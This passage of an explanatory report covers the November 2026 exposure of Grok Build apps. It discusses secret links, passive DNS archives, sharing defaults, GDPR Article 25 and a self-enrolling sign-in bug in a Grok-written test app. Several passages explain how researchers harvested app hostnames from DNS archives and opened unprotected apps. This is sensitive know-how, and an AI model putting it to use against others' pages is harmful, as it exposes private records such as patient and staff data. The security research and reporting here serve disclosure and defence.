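# The Grok Build data exposure reported by Claroc in November 2026

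## Grok Build, Claroc and the report of November 2026

Grok Build is a tool for making web apps without writing code. It is part of Grok, the chatbot of SpaceXSI, an AI company owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. A user describes an app in the chat, Grok writes the program, and the user can publish the app at its own web address, where other people can open it.

On 10 November 2026 the security firm Claroc reported that anyone could open 35,578 of these apps, nearly 95% of the live ones it had tried, without signing in. Most were games, calculators or simple promotional pages, but some held sensitive records, including a roster of hospital employees and a clinical briefing on an intensive-care patient (Popular AI, 2026, *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers*). Staff of SpaceXSI and the social network X had made 24 of the open apps. Claroc found the addresses in searchable records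 of people's web lookups. In the paid account it used for testing, the publishing screen had "Anyone with the link" selected by default. SpaceXSI replied that apps stay private until their makers choose to publish them, and it took the 24 staff-made apps offline.

### What the tool does and when it spread

Benji Taylor announced the app builder on X on 28 July 2026, promising that users could "build fully functional apps and publish them instantly, on a unique domain". It began as an early beta open only to subscribers of SuperGrok Heavy, the top plan. xAI (a former name of SpaceXSI) made the same offer on the beta's product page: "One click publishes it to a live link." On 19 August, SpaceXAI's *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026) announced that the tool was open to every plan, on the web and on phones. Claroc's report followed less than twelve weeks later.

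Every published app gets an address ending in grok.me unless the maker uses their own domain. The August announcement listed three choices of audience: the maker alone, anyone with the link, or the whole internet. By November the choices were called "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you", according to *Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for the German site KIberblick.

The company pitched the tool to two different groups, one of which was people who make things to show to others. The announcement opens with a calm driving game, and each app comes with a generated cover picture so that its link looks good in a chat or post. On X, games also get a play button. A "remix" option lets other people copy a published app and change it.

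Businesses were the other audience. The beta's product page suggested "internal tools that handle real workflows", and both company pages advertised connectors, which link Grok to the other software a business uses. Through a connector, Grok can pull in company data and turn it into charts that the user can explore and share immediately. So an employee who put a sales list into a Grok app was doing roughly what the company had suggested. Publishing a customer list involved the same step as publishing a driving game, although the two should have very different rules about who can open them.

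SpaceXAI also offered a separate store for "secrets", the keys one program uses to access another, so that makers did not have to write them into an app's code. The store protects those keys, but it does not control who can open the app or protect information the app shows, such as a name or a lab result.

### One name for two products, three names for one company

Grok Build is also the name of a command-line coding agent, which makes the case harder to search for. Software developers run the agent by typing into a text window, and it works on the files on their own computers. The August announcement calls it "Grok Build for the terminal" to distinguish the two, and says that users can export an app's code to GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, and continue working on it in the terminal.

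The command-line tool had a separate privacy incident. *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, by Gergely in the *Pragmatic Engineer* newsletter, reported that developers had noticed the tool uploading all the files in the folders where they were working. The developers had not asked for this, whereas in the case Claroc reported, people had put apps on the web themselves. The two incidents are easy to confuse because some of the November coverage described the app builder in the language of developer tools. Engadget ran the headline *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) (vibe coding means making software by telling an AI in ordinary language what it should do), and TechRadar ran *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

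Claroc's findings concern only the app builder inside the Grok chat.

The company has changed its name twice. It began as xAI and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. In the August announcement it offered developers the "SpaceXAI APIs", and by 22 October it was using its present name, spelt out in SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026), so it switched from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI within those nine weeks. Journalists treat the new name slightly differently, though the difference does not matter for the events of November. Le Monde Informatique's *Grok Build : plus de 35 000 applications IA accessibles sans authentification* (2026) introduces SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, as the publisher of Grok, while Kovar (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*, writes that SpaceX itself sells Grok through a "SpaceXSI program".

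### Claroc's stake in its own findings

Claroc sells security services for apps that people build with AI. Cornelißen points out that its report, "GhostShares 2", ends with an advertisement for these services, but also that the firm sets out its method openly. A company that sells such services earns more when its readers worry more, which is a reason to read certain parts of the report with some care.

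The count is the part of Claroc's report least open to slant, because anyone with the list of addresses could check whether each app loads for a visitor who has not signed in. SpaceXSI had a strong motive to challenge the number if it was wrong, but according to Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026), the company disputed Claroc's conclusions about the publishing process rather than its count. SpaceXSI also removed the 24 apps built by its own and X's staff, which it is unlikely to have done if Claroc had invented them.

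Claroc's assessment of how serious the exposed contents were depends on its own judgement. The firm decided what counted as "sensitive" and which cases to label "high or critical", and it also sells the remedy. Its figure for apps with private data is an estimate from a sample. Outsiders cannot check all of its examples, because Claroc does not name the 30 other organisations whose material it says it found. It had a good reason to withhold the names, since publishing them while the apps were still open would have pointed strangers to the data.

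### "Private apps", "leak" and "flaw"

Much of the press used stronger words than the findings support. 24 Канал's *Grok випадково відкрив доступ до внутрішніх даних SpaceXSI та тисяч користувачів* (2026), a Ukrainian account that draws on Engadget, said an error had let outsiders open "private apps". This is the least accurate of the common descriptions. Every app Claroc counted had been published on the web, and nobody has reported that Claroc got into an unpublished project.

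In *马斯克Grok泄露自家机密！SpaceX特斯拉工资绩效全曝光，患者隐私也没逃过*, written for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) separated two questions that the word "private" conflates, whether an app is private before its maker publishes it and who gets access afterward. SpaceXSI answered the first by stating that apps are private until shared. Claroc does not contest that, and its complaint is about who gets access after an app is published.

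In the worst cases, the published apps contained private data. A patient's lab results are private regardless of the setting a hospital employee picked for the page that shows them. A maker could also easily have sent a link to four colleagues and assumed the app was private in practice. "Private data in published apps" is a more accurate description than "private apps", which suggests a break-in.

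"Leak" may mislead in a different way, because most readers will take it to mean that the data reached someone who should not have had it. Dent wrote of sensitive data that leaked from thousands of users, and Fadilpašić described the tool as "leaking" it. Claroc showed that strangers could have opened the records, and its own researchers did open some. Popular AI notes that it remains unknown whether anyone else collected the material. "Exposure" is more careful because it means that outsiders could reach the data, whether or not any did.

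"Flaw", which is also Dent's word, is harder to judge because people use it in two ways. If it means a program doing something its designers did not intend, the open apps do not show one, since the setting named "Anyone with the link" let in anyone with the link. The word is fair if it also covers a design in which every part works but which leads people to publish what they meant to share with only a few colleagues. This is close to Claroc's position. It holds that the extra clicks before publishing protect nothing if the widest audience is already selected at the last step. Fadilpašić leaned the same way and blamed default options.

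The wider use has a recent precedent. In October 2026 a security researcher showed that outsiders could find some of the links people had shared from Muse, another product, through the same kind of lookup records that Claroc used. David Singleton, writing on X for Muse, called this a "design flaw" and said they had disabled sharing immediately. The accounts of SpaceXSI's reply include no comparable admission.

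Claroc did find one coding flaw, in a customer list app that it had Grok build as a test. The sign-in that Grok wrote let in unauthorized people. But that flaw was in Claroc's own test app, and it does not explain why more than 35,000 apps belonging to other people opened with no sign-in.

### The parts of a grok.me address

How strangers could find the apps depends on what happens when someone opens a link. Take an invented address for a hospital ward's staff rota:

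paper-otter-lamp.grok.me/rota/november

The part of the address before the first slash is the hostname, which names the site. All apps published at SpaceXSI's own addresses have hostnames ending in grok.me, and the words before that ending identify the app. The path, /rota/november, identifies a page within the app.

Computers on the internet reach one another by number, so a browser needs the number for the hostname paper-otter-lamp.grok.me before it can connect. It gets the number from the Domain Name System, or DNS, which works like a worldwide directory. The browser usually sends the hostname to a resolver, a server run by the user's internet provider, an employer or some other company, and the resolver sends back the number. The browser then connects to the machine at that number and requests the page /rota/november.

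The path therefore stays out of DNS, as Popular AI explains. The hostname, however, passes through DNS computers that neither the maker of the rota nor the nurse opening it controls, and some of their operators add the names they handle to searchable archives, known as passive DNS. On Grok Build, the hostname contains the odd string of words that makes an address look unguessable.

A server answers a browser's request with a three-digit code, such as the familiar 404 for a page that does not exist. A 200 means that the request succeeded, and a 401 means that the visitor must sign in first. Claroc sorted the live apps it had found by these codes, and 1,993 of them returned a 401 while the rest opened. A stranger who types the rota's full address gets a 401 if its maker requires a sign-in, but sees the names and shifts if the maker has left it open to anyone with the link.

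## Why an unguessable web address does not keep an app private

A maker who sets an app to "Anyone with the link" and sends the link to four colleagues is relying on the address alone to keep other people out. The server lets in anyone who has the address, without checking a name or password. Such an address is commonly called a secret link. Web developers call it a capability URL, because having it gives a person the capability to open the page.

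Secret links are common, and they work well for many purposes. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, a guide from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, gives password-reset emails, Doodle polls and guest passes for private Flickr photos as examples. Such links let people use a site they may visit only once without creating an account. They are also easy to pass on. Someone arranging a meeting between several organisations can send one link to a contact in each, who can forward it to the right colleagues.

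A secret link keeps strangers out only if nobody can guess it and nobody records it where outsiders can read it. Grok's random names were fairly hard to guess. But the random words were in the hostname, and hostnames end up in searchable archives.

### How hard a Grok address is to guess

Grok suggests four random words as the name of each app, and about half of the names Claroc found followed that pattern, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026). An invented example is paper-otter-lamp-river.grok.me. To work out how long guessing would take, we need to know how many words Grok chooses from. Assume 2,000:

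2,000 × 2,000 × 2,000 × 2,000 = 1.6 × 10^13

There are 16 trillion possible names. Popular AI reports that Claroc found 43,601 hostnames under grok.me, so roughly 20,000 of the 16 trillion belonged to apps.

1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 20,000 = 800 million

Someone trying names at random would need about 800 million tries for each app found. A program making 1,000 tries a second would find one about every nine days, and it would probably be a game or a calculator. Claroc estimated that about one open app in ten held internal or personal data, so finding one of those would take around three months. Finding one particular app, such as the rota of a particular ward, would take 8 trillion tries on average, or about 250 years at that rate.

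These figures depend heavily on the assumed word list, because doubling its length multiplies the number of names by sixteen.

| Words in the list | Possible names | Tries per app found | Time at 1,000 tries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 trillion | 50 million | 14 hours |
| 2,000 | 16 trillion | 800 million | 9 days |
| 4,000 | 256 trillion | 12.8 billion | 5 months |
| 8,000 | 4,096 trillion | 205 billion | 6.5 years |

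A patient guesser with a list of 1,000 words could find a fair number of apps, but SpaceXSI would have a good chance of noticing a program that requested a thousand wrong names every second.

Tennison recommends a much higher minimum of 120 random bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so 120 bits gives about 10^36. Four words from a list of 2,000 give about 44 bits. By that standard, Grok's names were weak secrets even before anyone recorded them, though in practice they would have stopped a casual guesser or someone looking for a specific app.

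Not every app had a random name. In its August announcement, xAI showed the calm driving game at driver.grok.me, which a program trying every word in an English dictionary would find within minutes. That hardly matters for a game that xAI wants people to play, but it might matter a good deal for a timesheet named after the firm that uses it, which would be nearly as easy to find.

### How a lookup ends up in a searchable archive

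Claroc could build its list without guessing this way, because other people's visits had already left the names on record. Suppose the maker of the ward rota sends the link to only one nurse.

1. The nurse taps the link, and the phone looks up the hostname through a resolver.
2. A sensor at the resolver, or elsewhere along the route, copies the DNS response into an archive. The copy includes the hostname.
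3. Later, someone with an account at the archive searches for names belonging to the app builder's domain, and the rota's hostname is in the results.

Security teams use these archives to investigate attacks and phishing sites, for instance to find out when a suspicious name first appeared. According to the March 2024 glossary of DNS terms from the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards, users can search the stored records by more than the exact name. An investigator who knows one address used by a criminal can look for others connected to it. In the same way, a stranger who knows only the ending that all Grok apps share can get a list of the words that come before it.

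A stored response contains the hostname and the number but need not contain anything about the nurse. Some systems also keep the queries, which raises privacy concerns, according to the glossary. The response alone is enough to expose the rota, because the secrecy of the hostname is its only protection.

Nobody in this chain misbehaved, since the nurse did not forward the link and the resolver did its normal job. Encrypting the connection between the phone and the resolver would not help, because the resolver has to read the hostname to answer. The hostname may be exposed even if the nurse never opens the app. The maker's own test of the finished app causes a lookup, and many chat programs cause another when they fetch a preview of a pasted link.

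An archive holds only the names that its sensors have picked up, so some Grok apps were probably missing from Claroc's list, and the total number of projects remains unknown. But a maker cannot safely count on an app being missing from the archive, because there is no way to tell in advance which resolver each colleague's phone will use.

Hostnames also collect outside DNS archives, in company proxy logs, monitoring tools and public certificate logs (Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta Muse*). Certificates are the digital documents that let a browser check it has reached the right site. If a service gets a separate certificate for each hostname, the name can become public before anyone opens the page.

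### Secrets in the path

Many services put the random part of a link after the first slash instead. An invented example is share.example/rota/ followed by a long string of letters and digits. The sample addresses that Tennison prints for Dropbox, the online world Second Life and the storage system Tahoe-LAFS all have this form. In the invented example, the browser looks up only share.example, which is the same for every page on the service. A passive DNS archive would therefore show that people use the service, but it would not contain any working links to users' pages.

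Security is still a plausible reason to give each app its own hostname. Browsers treat pages on the same host as belonging together, so code written by one user could misuse the privileges of another page there. Tennison describes sites that put untrusted users' content on separate domains to prevent this. Grok hosts programs made by strangers, so separate hostnames would give it some of the same protection. The Hacker News reports that ChatGPT's app builder also gives each app its own subdomain. The arrangement becomes a problem when knowing the hostname is also what lets someone open the app.

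A secret in the path can still get out. The recipient can forward it, and the service has no way to distinguish the person the maker had in mind from the person who got the email third-hand. Tennison lists many less obvious routes:

- Someone reads the address bar over a user's shoulder or during a presentation.
- Web servers and browsers save the address in plain text in their logs and histories.
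- A program that syncs browser histories, or a browser add-on, sends the address to another company.
- A script from another company, running on the page, reads the address and stores it.
- A user pastes the address into the search bar with a stray space, and the browser sends it to a search engine.
- The browser itself sends the address to its maker to check for phishing.

Search engines can pick up addresses from any of these places, Tennison warns, and then list the pages in their results.

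Another route on the list is through the browser, which may send a page's address to another site when a visitor follows a link there or the page loads an image from it. The major browsers have since changed this and normally send only the hostname. That protects a secret in the path, but a Grok app's secret is in the hostname.

If everyone uses the same link and it leaks, cancelling it locks out the whole ward as well as the stranger. Services can reduce the problem by giving each person a different link or by making links expire. A password-reset link may work only once, or for fifteen minutes, but a staff rota has to open every day for months on a dozen phones, and each visit is another chance for the address to leak.

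People at the W3C disagreed about whether developers should use secret links. The W3C draft of February 2014 warned that "URLs cannot generally be kept secret". Noah Mendelsohn, whose comments Meijer (2014) quoted on a W3C mailing list, wanted to go further. He accepted that relying on a secret link was sometimes reasonable, but he thought it a mistake to encourage the practice because the web was not designed to keep addresses secret. Tennison's later text is milder and says only that "URLs are not generally required to be kept secret". It still tells developers to weigh the risks for each application, and says that a secret link will not be secure enough for some of them. The clinical briefing on an intensive-care patient that Claroc found is a clear example.

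Studio 24, a web agency, told developers in its rules for the W3C's website to assume that every address is public and never to put sensitive or personal information in one.

### The shared conversations on Muse

Meta's AI assistant Muse broke that last rule on a large scale. In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described Muse as "built from the ground up for privacy and security". On 18 October, about three weeks before its report on Grok, Claroc published an investigation of the links Muse users created to share conversations.

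Sharing a conversation created a web page with its own hostname, which combined the conversation's title with a random identifier. Claroc's invented example begins with home-sale-budget-9f21c8a3. Claroc judged the real identifiers long enough to be hard to guess, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026). But every time someone opened a shared page, the browser looked up the full hostname, which could then end up in a passive DNS archive.

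Claroc searched a commercial archive for hostnames under the domain that Muse used for shared pages. The researchers had expected collecting them to take real effort. "It took one query," they wrote in an Ars Technica passage reprinted in Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026). After removing names that came from unrelated automated scanning, they had more than 6,800 hostnames of shared conversations, each containing everything needed to rebuild its link.

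They opened a few hundred. Most were unremarkable, such as small firms' offers and calendars of events. Others looked as if the user had meant them for only a few people:

- a marketing company's revenue review, marked for its chief executive
- a small-business owner's loan application, including the amount
- a company's holiday calendar with the names of its employees
- a property investor's report with addresses, mortgages, income and returns
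- notes for a confidential call with a recruiter about a job at an AI lab, naming an internal contact and the time of the meeting
- a to-do list containing a bank's fraud warning, part of an account number and details of transactions

A simple program that fetched one of these pages would have got little from it, because Muse used code running in the visitor's browser to load the conversation. An ordinary browser showed the whole conversation, and Claroc's researchers could read conversations in a private window without being logged in to any account.

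Muse did use a robots.txt file to ask search engines and other automated visitors not to visit the shared conversations. Visitors can ignore such a request, and it does not affect what a DNS archive records. Claroc also found more than 75 saved Muse pages on a public website scanner, Cornelißen reports.

The titles in Muse hostnames made the exposure worse, because someone reading a list of them could pick out the loan applications without opening anything. Grok's hostnames were random words, like paper-otter-lamp-river, so Claroc had to load the apps to find out which ones held patient records. Meta paused sharing after the report, but the old Muse hostnames outlasted the pages and remain in the archives, where a title can reveal a secret even without the conversation. Cornelißen gives the invented example "Kreditantrag Bäckerei Müller", a loan application by Müller's bakery.

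Strangers could use a Muse link because its hostname contained the random identifier. Meta also put the title in the hostname, and Ars Technica blamed the discovery on that decision, which seems slightly wrong. The title showed what a page was about, but links without titles would have been just as easy to collect, as the Grok names later were.

The figure of 6,800 is a count of hostnames, not of sensitive conversations. Claroc looked at only a few hundred pages and did not contact the people or companies involved, so nobody has confirmed which of them meant their pages to be public. The firm found no evidence of misuse, but could not establish whether anyone else had found the links. The finding does show that a long random identifier gave no protection once it was in the hostname.

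### The Grok chats in Google's results

Shared Grok conversations had already become public in 2025 by a different route. Forbes reported that August that Google had indexed more than 370,000 of them. When a user pressed the share button, Grok created a page for the conversation with its own address. The identifier was in the path, after grok.com/share/, so a DNS archive would have recorded only grok.com. The links had this protection, which Muse and the Grok apps lacked, but strangers could still find the conversations through Google.

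Search engines use programs called crawlers, which follow links from page to page and read lists of addresses that websites supply. When a crawler reaches a shared chat that needs no sign-in, it can copy the text into the search engine's index unless the site has opted out of indexing. In July 2026, chats shared from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, also appeared in Google. According to Cornelißen, Google found them through publicly posted links.

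Private material is easier to find with a search engine than with a DNS archive. A search engine needs no special account and finds pages by their content, so a person's name or the name of an illness may be enough to bring up a conversation. A DNS archive supplies only hostnames, which then have to be opened one at a time or with a program. But a user could also discover that their own chat had been indexed by typing a few of its words into Google. To learn that a ward rota's address was in a passive DNS archive, its maker would have had to know that such archives exist and get access to one.

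## The preselected sharing setting and the dispute over it

Before a Grok app goes live, its maker sees a screen with options for who can open it. "Only you" limits access to the maker's account, and "Invited users" adds people the maker names. "Anyone with the link" lets in anyone who has the address, which in practice includes strangers who find it by searching DNS archives.

In the paid account Claroc used, "Anyone with the link" was already selected when the user reached the sharing choice. A maker who continued without changing it opened the app to anyone who had the link. To share it with only four colleagues, the maker had to notice the setting, switch to "Invited users" and name them.

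Claroc also tested the narrowest setting, "Only you". After the researchers switched to it, strangers could not open the page or reach the data interface, the address from which a page fetches its records, henry reports. The interface needs a separate check because an app can hide its page and still give the records to anyone who requests them directly. Unpublishing an app took it offline within seconds. henry mentions no similar test of "Invited users", the setting a hospital ward or sales team would need because "Only you" also shuts out colleagues.

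### What one paid account can show

Claroc saw the default while publishing two apps of its own from a single account, according to Radar Digital. That proves that at least one paying customer started from the widest setting. Other makers may have seen a different default. SpaceXSI could have set different ones for free plans, company accounts or the phone apps, and software companies often show different users different versions of a screen to compare them. The default may also have changed since the summer, as the names of the options did. If the screen remembers a maker's last choice, the second test app added little evidence to the first.

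A dozen people on different plans could fill most of these gaps in an afternoon if each published a blank app and recorded which sharing option was preselected. SpaceXSI could do it faster by saying which option it preselects for customers and when that began. In its reported reply, the company gave only the default for staff and did not deny what Claroc saw. Claroc's account was probably not a rare exception, because SpaceXSI would have had a strong reason to mention a safe default for customers if it had one.

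The share of open apps, nearly 95%, is weaker evidence of the default's effect than it looks. Most of the apps were harmless, and their makers presumably wanted visitors and would have opened them under any default. A better test would count how many makers of apps with internal material chose a narrower setting. Claroc could not run this test because it could not see inside the 1,993 apps that denied it access.

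It is possible to put a limit on the answer, though. Claroc's estimate of one open app in ten with sensitive or internal material comes to roughly 3,560 apps. Suppose that every one of the 1,993 closed apps held such material too:

3,560 ÷ (3,560 + 1,993) = 64%

Even on the assumption most favorable to Grok's makers, nearly two-thirds of the apps in Claroc's list that contained internal material were open. The true share across all Grok apps may be lower, because closed apps probably get fewer visitors and therefore appear less often in DNS archives. Some app creators may also have been happy for outsiders to see material that Claroc counted as internal.

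### The comparison with ChatGPT

Claroc also shared a test app from ChatGPT, where the sharing panel defaulted to "Only me". henry notes that a stranger could also find a ChatGPT app's address in a DNS archive, but would not have been able to open the test app. Both tools offer a private setting, but Grok Build did not preselect it.

The test shows that an app builder of this kind can work with a private default. Neither henry nor Cornelißen reports how many ChatGPT apps are open, so the test doesn't establish that ChatGPT users expose less data than Grok users. Anyone who switches a ChatGPT app to a public link runs the same risk as on Grok.

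A private default also causes mistakes, but people notice them. If someone builds a quiz for friends and forgets to change the setting, the friends can't open it. They will complain within minutes, and the maker can change the setting. If the setting is too wide, the colleagues who receive the link can open the app as planned, so nobody has a reason to complain and the maker may never learn of the mistake.

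### SpaceXSI's argument, premise by premise

SpaceXSI made its case in a statement to journalists. 凤凰网's *马斯克自家AI暴露自家机密？* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, gives it in one sentence with three premises:

1. Grok apps are private until their makers share them.
2. Publishing takes several steps.
3. Employees' accounts start at "Only you".

The conclusion SpaceXSI seems to want readers to draw is that open apps are open because their makers chose to open them.

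Claroc does not contest the first premise, which would be a good answer to a charge that Grok published apps by itself. SpaceXSI disputed that reading, according to Radar Digital. But the premise does not address who can see an app once it is published, and it would be equally true if every app were shared with only four invited colleagues.

The second premise matters only if one of the steps makes people think about the audience. Someone can confirm four times that they want to publish without considering who will see the result. Claroc replies that extra clicks protect nothing if the last screen already has everyone selected. Januschewsky (2026) agrees in *Grok-Apps offen*, a consultant's sharply critical blog post, and adds that more steps only lengthen the time during which the maker is not paying attention.

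This is a slight overstatement. A careful maker could catch the mistake on a screen that names the audience, and some makers did end up with closed apps. How much the steps help depends on what each one involves, and the reported statement does not include that detail. "Several steps" also seems inconsistent with the July product page, where the company advertised publishing in one click, though the process may have grown longer since then.

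The third premise concerns the default setting for SpaceXSI staff accounts. The hospital employee who published a staff roster did not have such an account, so the staff default does not show what that person saw on the screen. It may even count against the company. If the steps before publication were enough protection, SpaceXSI's staff would not need a safer default. By preselecting "Only you" for them, the company treated the default as something that affects what becomes public.

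One possible defence is that staff handle company secrets while most customers publish games. This is less convincing because the company also pitched the tool to businesses for their internal data.

### Choosing to publish, choosing an audience, and understanding the choice

Claroc and SpaceXSI agree that every maker of an open app decided to publish it. It is much less clear whether every maker also decided who could open it. An app whose maker read all three options and picked the link would behave the same as one whose maker never looked at them. An outside researcher cannot tell these cases apart, but SpaceXSI might be able to if its records show whether a user touched the setting.

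People may misunderstand a sharing setting even when they choose it deliberately. Someone who has made a ward rota might select "Anyone with the link" while thinking only of the colleagues who will receive the link, without realizing that the setting also lets strangers in.

The August wording made this misreading easier. xAI listed "anyone with the link" between "just you" and "the whole internet", so a reasonable person would have thought the link setting was far from public. By November, the screen no longer offered "the whole internet" as a separate choice.

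There is a little direct evidence that Grok users have misunderstood sharing before. Fortune (2025) reported that after Google indexed shared Grok chats in 2025, Forbes contacted two people who had shared theirs, and neither knew the chats were public. Two people are too few to show how common the mistake was, and they had shared conversations rather than apps. Nobody has reported a survey of the people who made the open apps.

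According to henry, some users on X said the makers had opened the access themselves, while others blamed Grok's settings. Both could be right about different apps. The difference matters for the remedy because a private default protects a maker who never looked at the setting but does less for the maker of the rota, who has to switch from "Only you" anyway to let colleagues in. The link is the quickest alternative because it needs no list of names.

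### How strongly defaults steer people

Psychologists have measured the effect of preselected options many times. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined a state where people are not donors unless they sign up, and 42% agreed to donate. A second group imagined a state where everyone is a donor unless they opt out, and 82% stayed in. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed to donate.

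Changing the answer took one click, so effort explains little of the gap. The same is true of Grok's sharing setting. The answers from the group without a default show roughly what people wanted when nothing steered them. The equivalent for Grok would be a publishing screen with no option selected, where makers would have to pick one before continuing. Their choices would show how many makers of internal tools want a public link.

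The organ donation experiment tested only one decision, and it was hypothetical. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). The results varied a lot. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Users could easily take a preselected option in a company's own publishing screen as a recommendation.

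By a standard formula, the average of 0.68 standard deviations multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 3.4. The table applies this to 100 imaginary makers of apps with internal data.

| Would choose the link if a narrower option were preselected | Would end up with the link if it were preselected | Open because of the default |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 20 | 46 | 26 |
| 50 | 77 | 27 |

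If few such makers want a public link, the default accounts for most of the open apps. If half of them would choose the link anyway, the default accounts for about a third. These numbers are only a rough guide, because we don't know which row is closest to Grok and the studies behind the average were not about publishing software. But they suggest that both sides overstate their case a bit. It would be surprising if the default had made no difference, or if changing it would have closed every app that should have been closed.

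### The 24 open staff apps

Strangers could open 24 apps made by staff of SpaceXSI and X, some containing confidential sales material. That is odd if employees' accounts start at "Only you". Januschewsky sees only two explanations and considers both bad: either employees knowingly shared the material with the whole world, or the default was not as the company describes it. There are a few other possible explanations.

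According to henry, SpaceXSI says that an employee has to change the setting to make an app public. Employees had an ordinary reason to change it, since a sales map or a plan for a new colleague is not much use if only its author can open it. They may have made the same mistake as the maker of the rota, without intending to share anything with the world. If so, these apps are evidence of a misleading option rather than a bad default.

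SpaceXSI may have introduced the staff default after some or all of the 24 apps went up. Its reported statement describes how staff accounts are set in the present tense and gives no starting date, so it would be accurate even in that case.

**The apps may be older than the August controls.** Basenor's *Grok Adds App Sharing and Access Controls for Builders* (2026), a post on a shop's blog, dates the sharing controls to 20 August and says that apps had "limited visibility controls" until then. xAI's announcement the day before is loosely consistent with this, as it lists publishing and sharing among the improvements since July. If so, all 24 apps came from the first 23 days of a tool that had existed for 15 weeks. That is possible, as a company's own staff often try a new product early. It would also mean that the company left these apps open for more than eleven weeks after it could close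 them.

Staff used other accounts, and an employee who built an app from a personal paid account may have seen the same screen as Claroc. Some of the apps came from X, and it is unclear from the reported statement whether "employee accounts" includes those of X's staff.

The first explanation seems the most likely for at least some of the apps, because the documents were of a kind that people make for colleagues. The first and third explanations could also both apply. The August announcement lists no way to invite named people, so an employee who relied on that list would have seen the link as the narrowest setting that gave a colleague access. Basenor's account conflicts with the announcement on this point, because it describes a team-shared option on 20 August.

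The number 24 is hard to interpret without knowing how many apps staff published in total. If they published a thousand, nearly all were set to "Only you", but if they published thirty, few were. SpaceXSI could clear up most of this by disclosing that total, the date each of the 24 apps was published, and the date the staff default began.

### Data protection by default under the GDPR

In the European Union, the choice of default is also a legal question. Article 25(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires data protection by default, which Januschewsky explains as a rule that the most privacy-friendly setting must be active from the start. The article itself requires an organisation to process, by default, only the personal data needed for each purpose. It also limits access, so that "by default personal data are not made accessible without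 the individual's intervention" to an indefinite number of people.

A page that anyone on the internet can open seems to count as accessible to an indefinite number of people. On a hospital roster, "the individual" who must intervene is more naturally the nurse named on it, who did not publish it, though SpaceXSI might answer that the maker intervenes by pressing publish. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, sides with the first reading in its 2020 guidelines on Article 25, which say that the people whose data it is should have a chance to intervene before it goes onto the open internet.

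It is less clear who would be responsible. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a staff roster, that would normally be the hospital, even though SpaceXSI designed the screen. The law's introductory text only encourages software makers to consider data protection. A European hospital might therefore have broken the rule by accepting SpaceXSI's default, while SpaceXSI could argue that it only supplied the tool. A regulator could reject that argument if it found that SpaceXSI itself decided enough about how the data was used to count as a controller.

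In September 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million, in part because it had set children's accounts to public by default. New users saw a prompt to make their accounts private but could skip it. The decision gives some support to Claroc's view that letting users change a setting does not make up for a bad default. The parallel is imperfect because the case concerned children and TikTok was plainly the controller of its users' accounts.

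Digital Journal had earlier argued that Grok's public chat links of 2025 violated Article 25 because search engines could crawl them, making the audience unlimited. That was a journalist's reading of the law, and it concerned a different feature. Ireland's regulator opened a large inquiry into X that involved Grok in February 2026, Januschewsky notes, but the app builder did not exist until five months later. Cornelißen, henry and Radar Digital, all writing within two days of Claroc's report, mention no regulator that had applied Article 25(2) to the open apps.

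## Why a Google sign-in did not keep strangers out of a test app

A hotel receptionist checks a passport to establish who a guest is, then looks in the booking system to see whether that person has a room. The first check is authentication, and the second is authorization, which means deciding what someone may do. The hotel needs both, because a genuine passport doesn't entitle a tourist to a room that somebody else booked.

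A "Continue with Google" button on a web app confirms that a visitor controls a certain Google account, but not that the visitor works in a given sales team. The app has to keep its own list of team members and look each visitor up in it. Anyone can open a Google account in a few minutes, so an app without a working lookup keeps out almost nobody.

### Claroc's two test apps

Claroc wanted to see what protection Grok adds on its own, so it had Grok build two apps and filled them with invented data. Claroc published both with the preselected setting, "Anyone with the link", so only the apps' own code could keep strangers out.

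One was a contact list that Grok gave a database but no sign-in, The Hacker News reports. The researchers opened it in a private browser window without signing in and added a row, which the next visitor saw. An app without a sign-in cannot distinguish its owner from a stranger. That would be fine for a guest book, but in a firm's list of suppliers, a stranger could add a false entry with their own phone number, and the staff could not tell who wrote it.

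The other app, a customer list for a sales team of four, looked safer because it had two sign-in buttons, "Continue with Google" and "Continue with X". The Hacker News writes that Grok added the buttons on its own, while Cornelißen writes that Grok built the team sign-in on request. Both could be right if Claroc asked for a team app without specifying the buttons.

The researchers then signed in with a Google account that did not belong to the owner and that nobody had invited. They could see every customer, and they edited one record and deleted another.

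### How the code let everyone join the team

The researchers found the cause by reading the code, according to henry. The app did check whether a visitor belonged to the team, but it added the visitor to the team first. In simplified form, it worked like this:

```
when someone signs in:
    add them to the team
    if they are in the team:
        show the customers
    else:
        refuse entry
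```

Say the team consists of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, and a stranger called Eve finds the address.

1. Eve clicks "Continue with Google", and Google confirms that she is Eve.
2. The app adds Eve to the team, which now has five members.
3. The app looks for Eve in the team and finds her.
4. The app shows Eve the customers.

The app makes everyone a member before it checks membership, so the line that refuses entry can never run. henry compares this to adding someone to a group chat and then checking whether they are in it.

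A correct version keeps joining the team separate from signing in:

```
when the owner invites someone:
    add them to the team

when someone signs in:
    if they are in the team:
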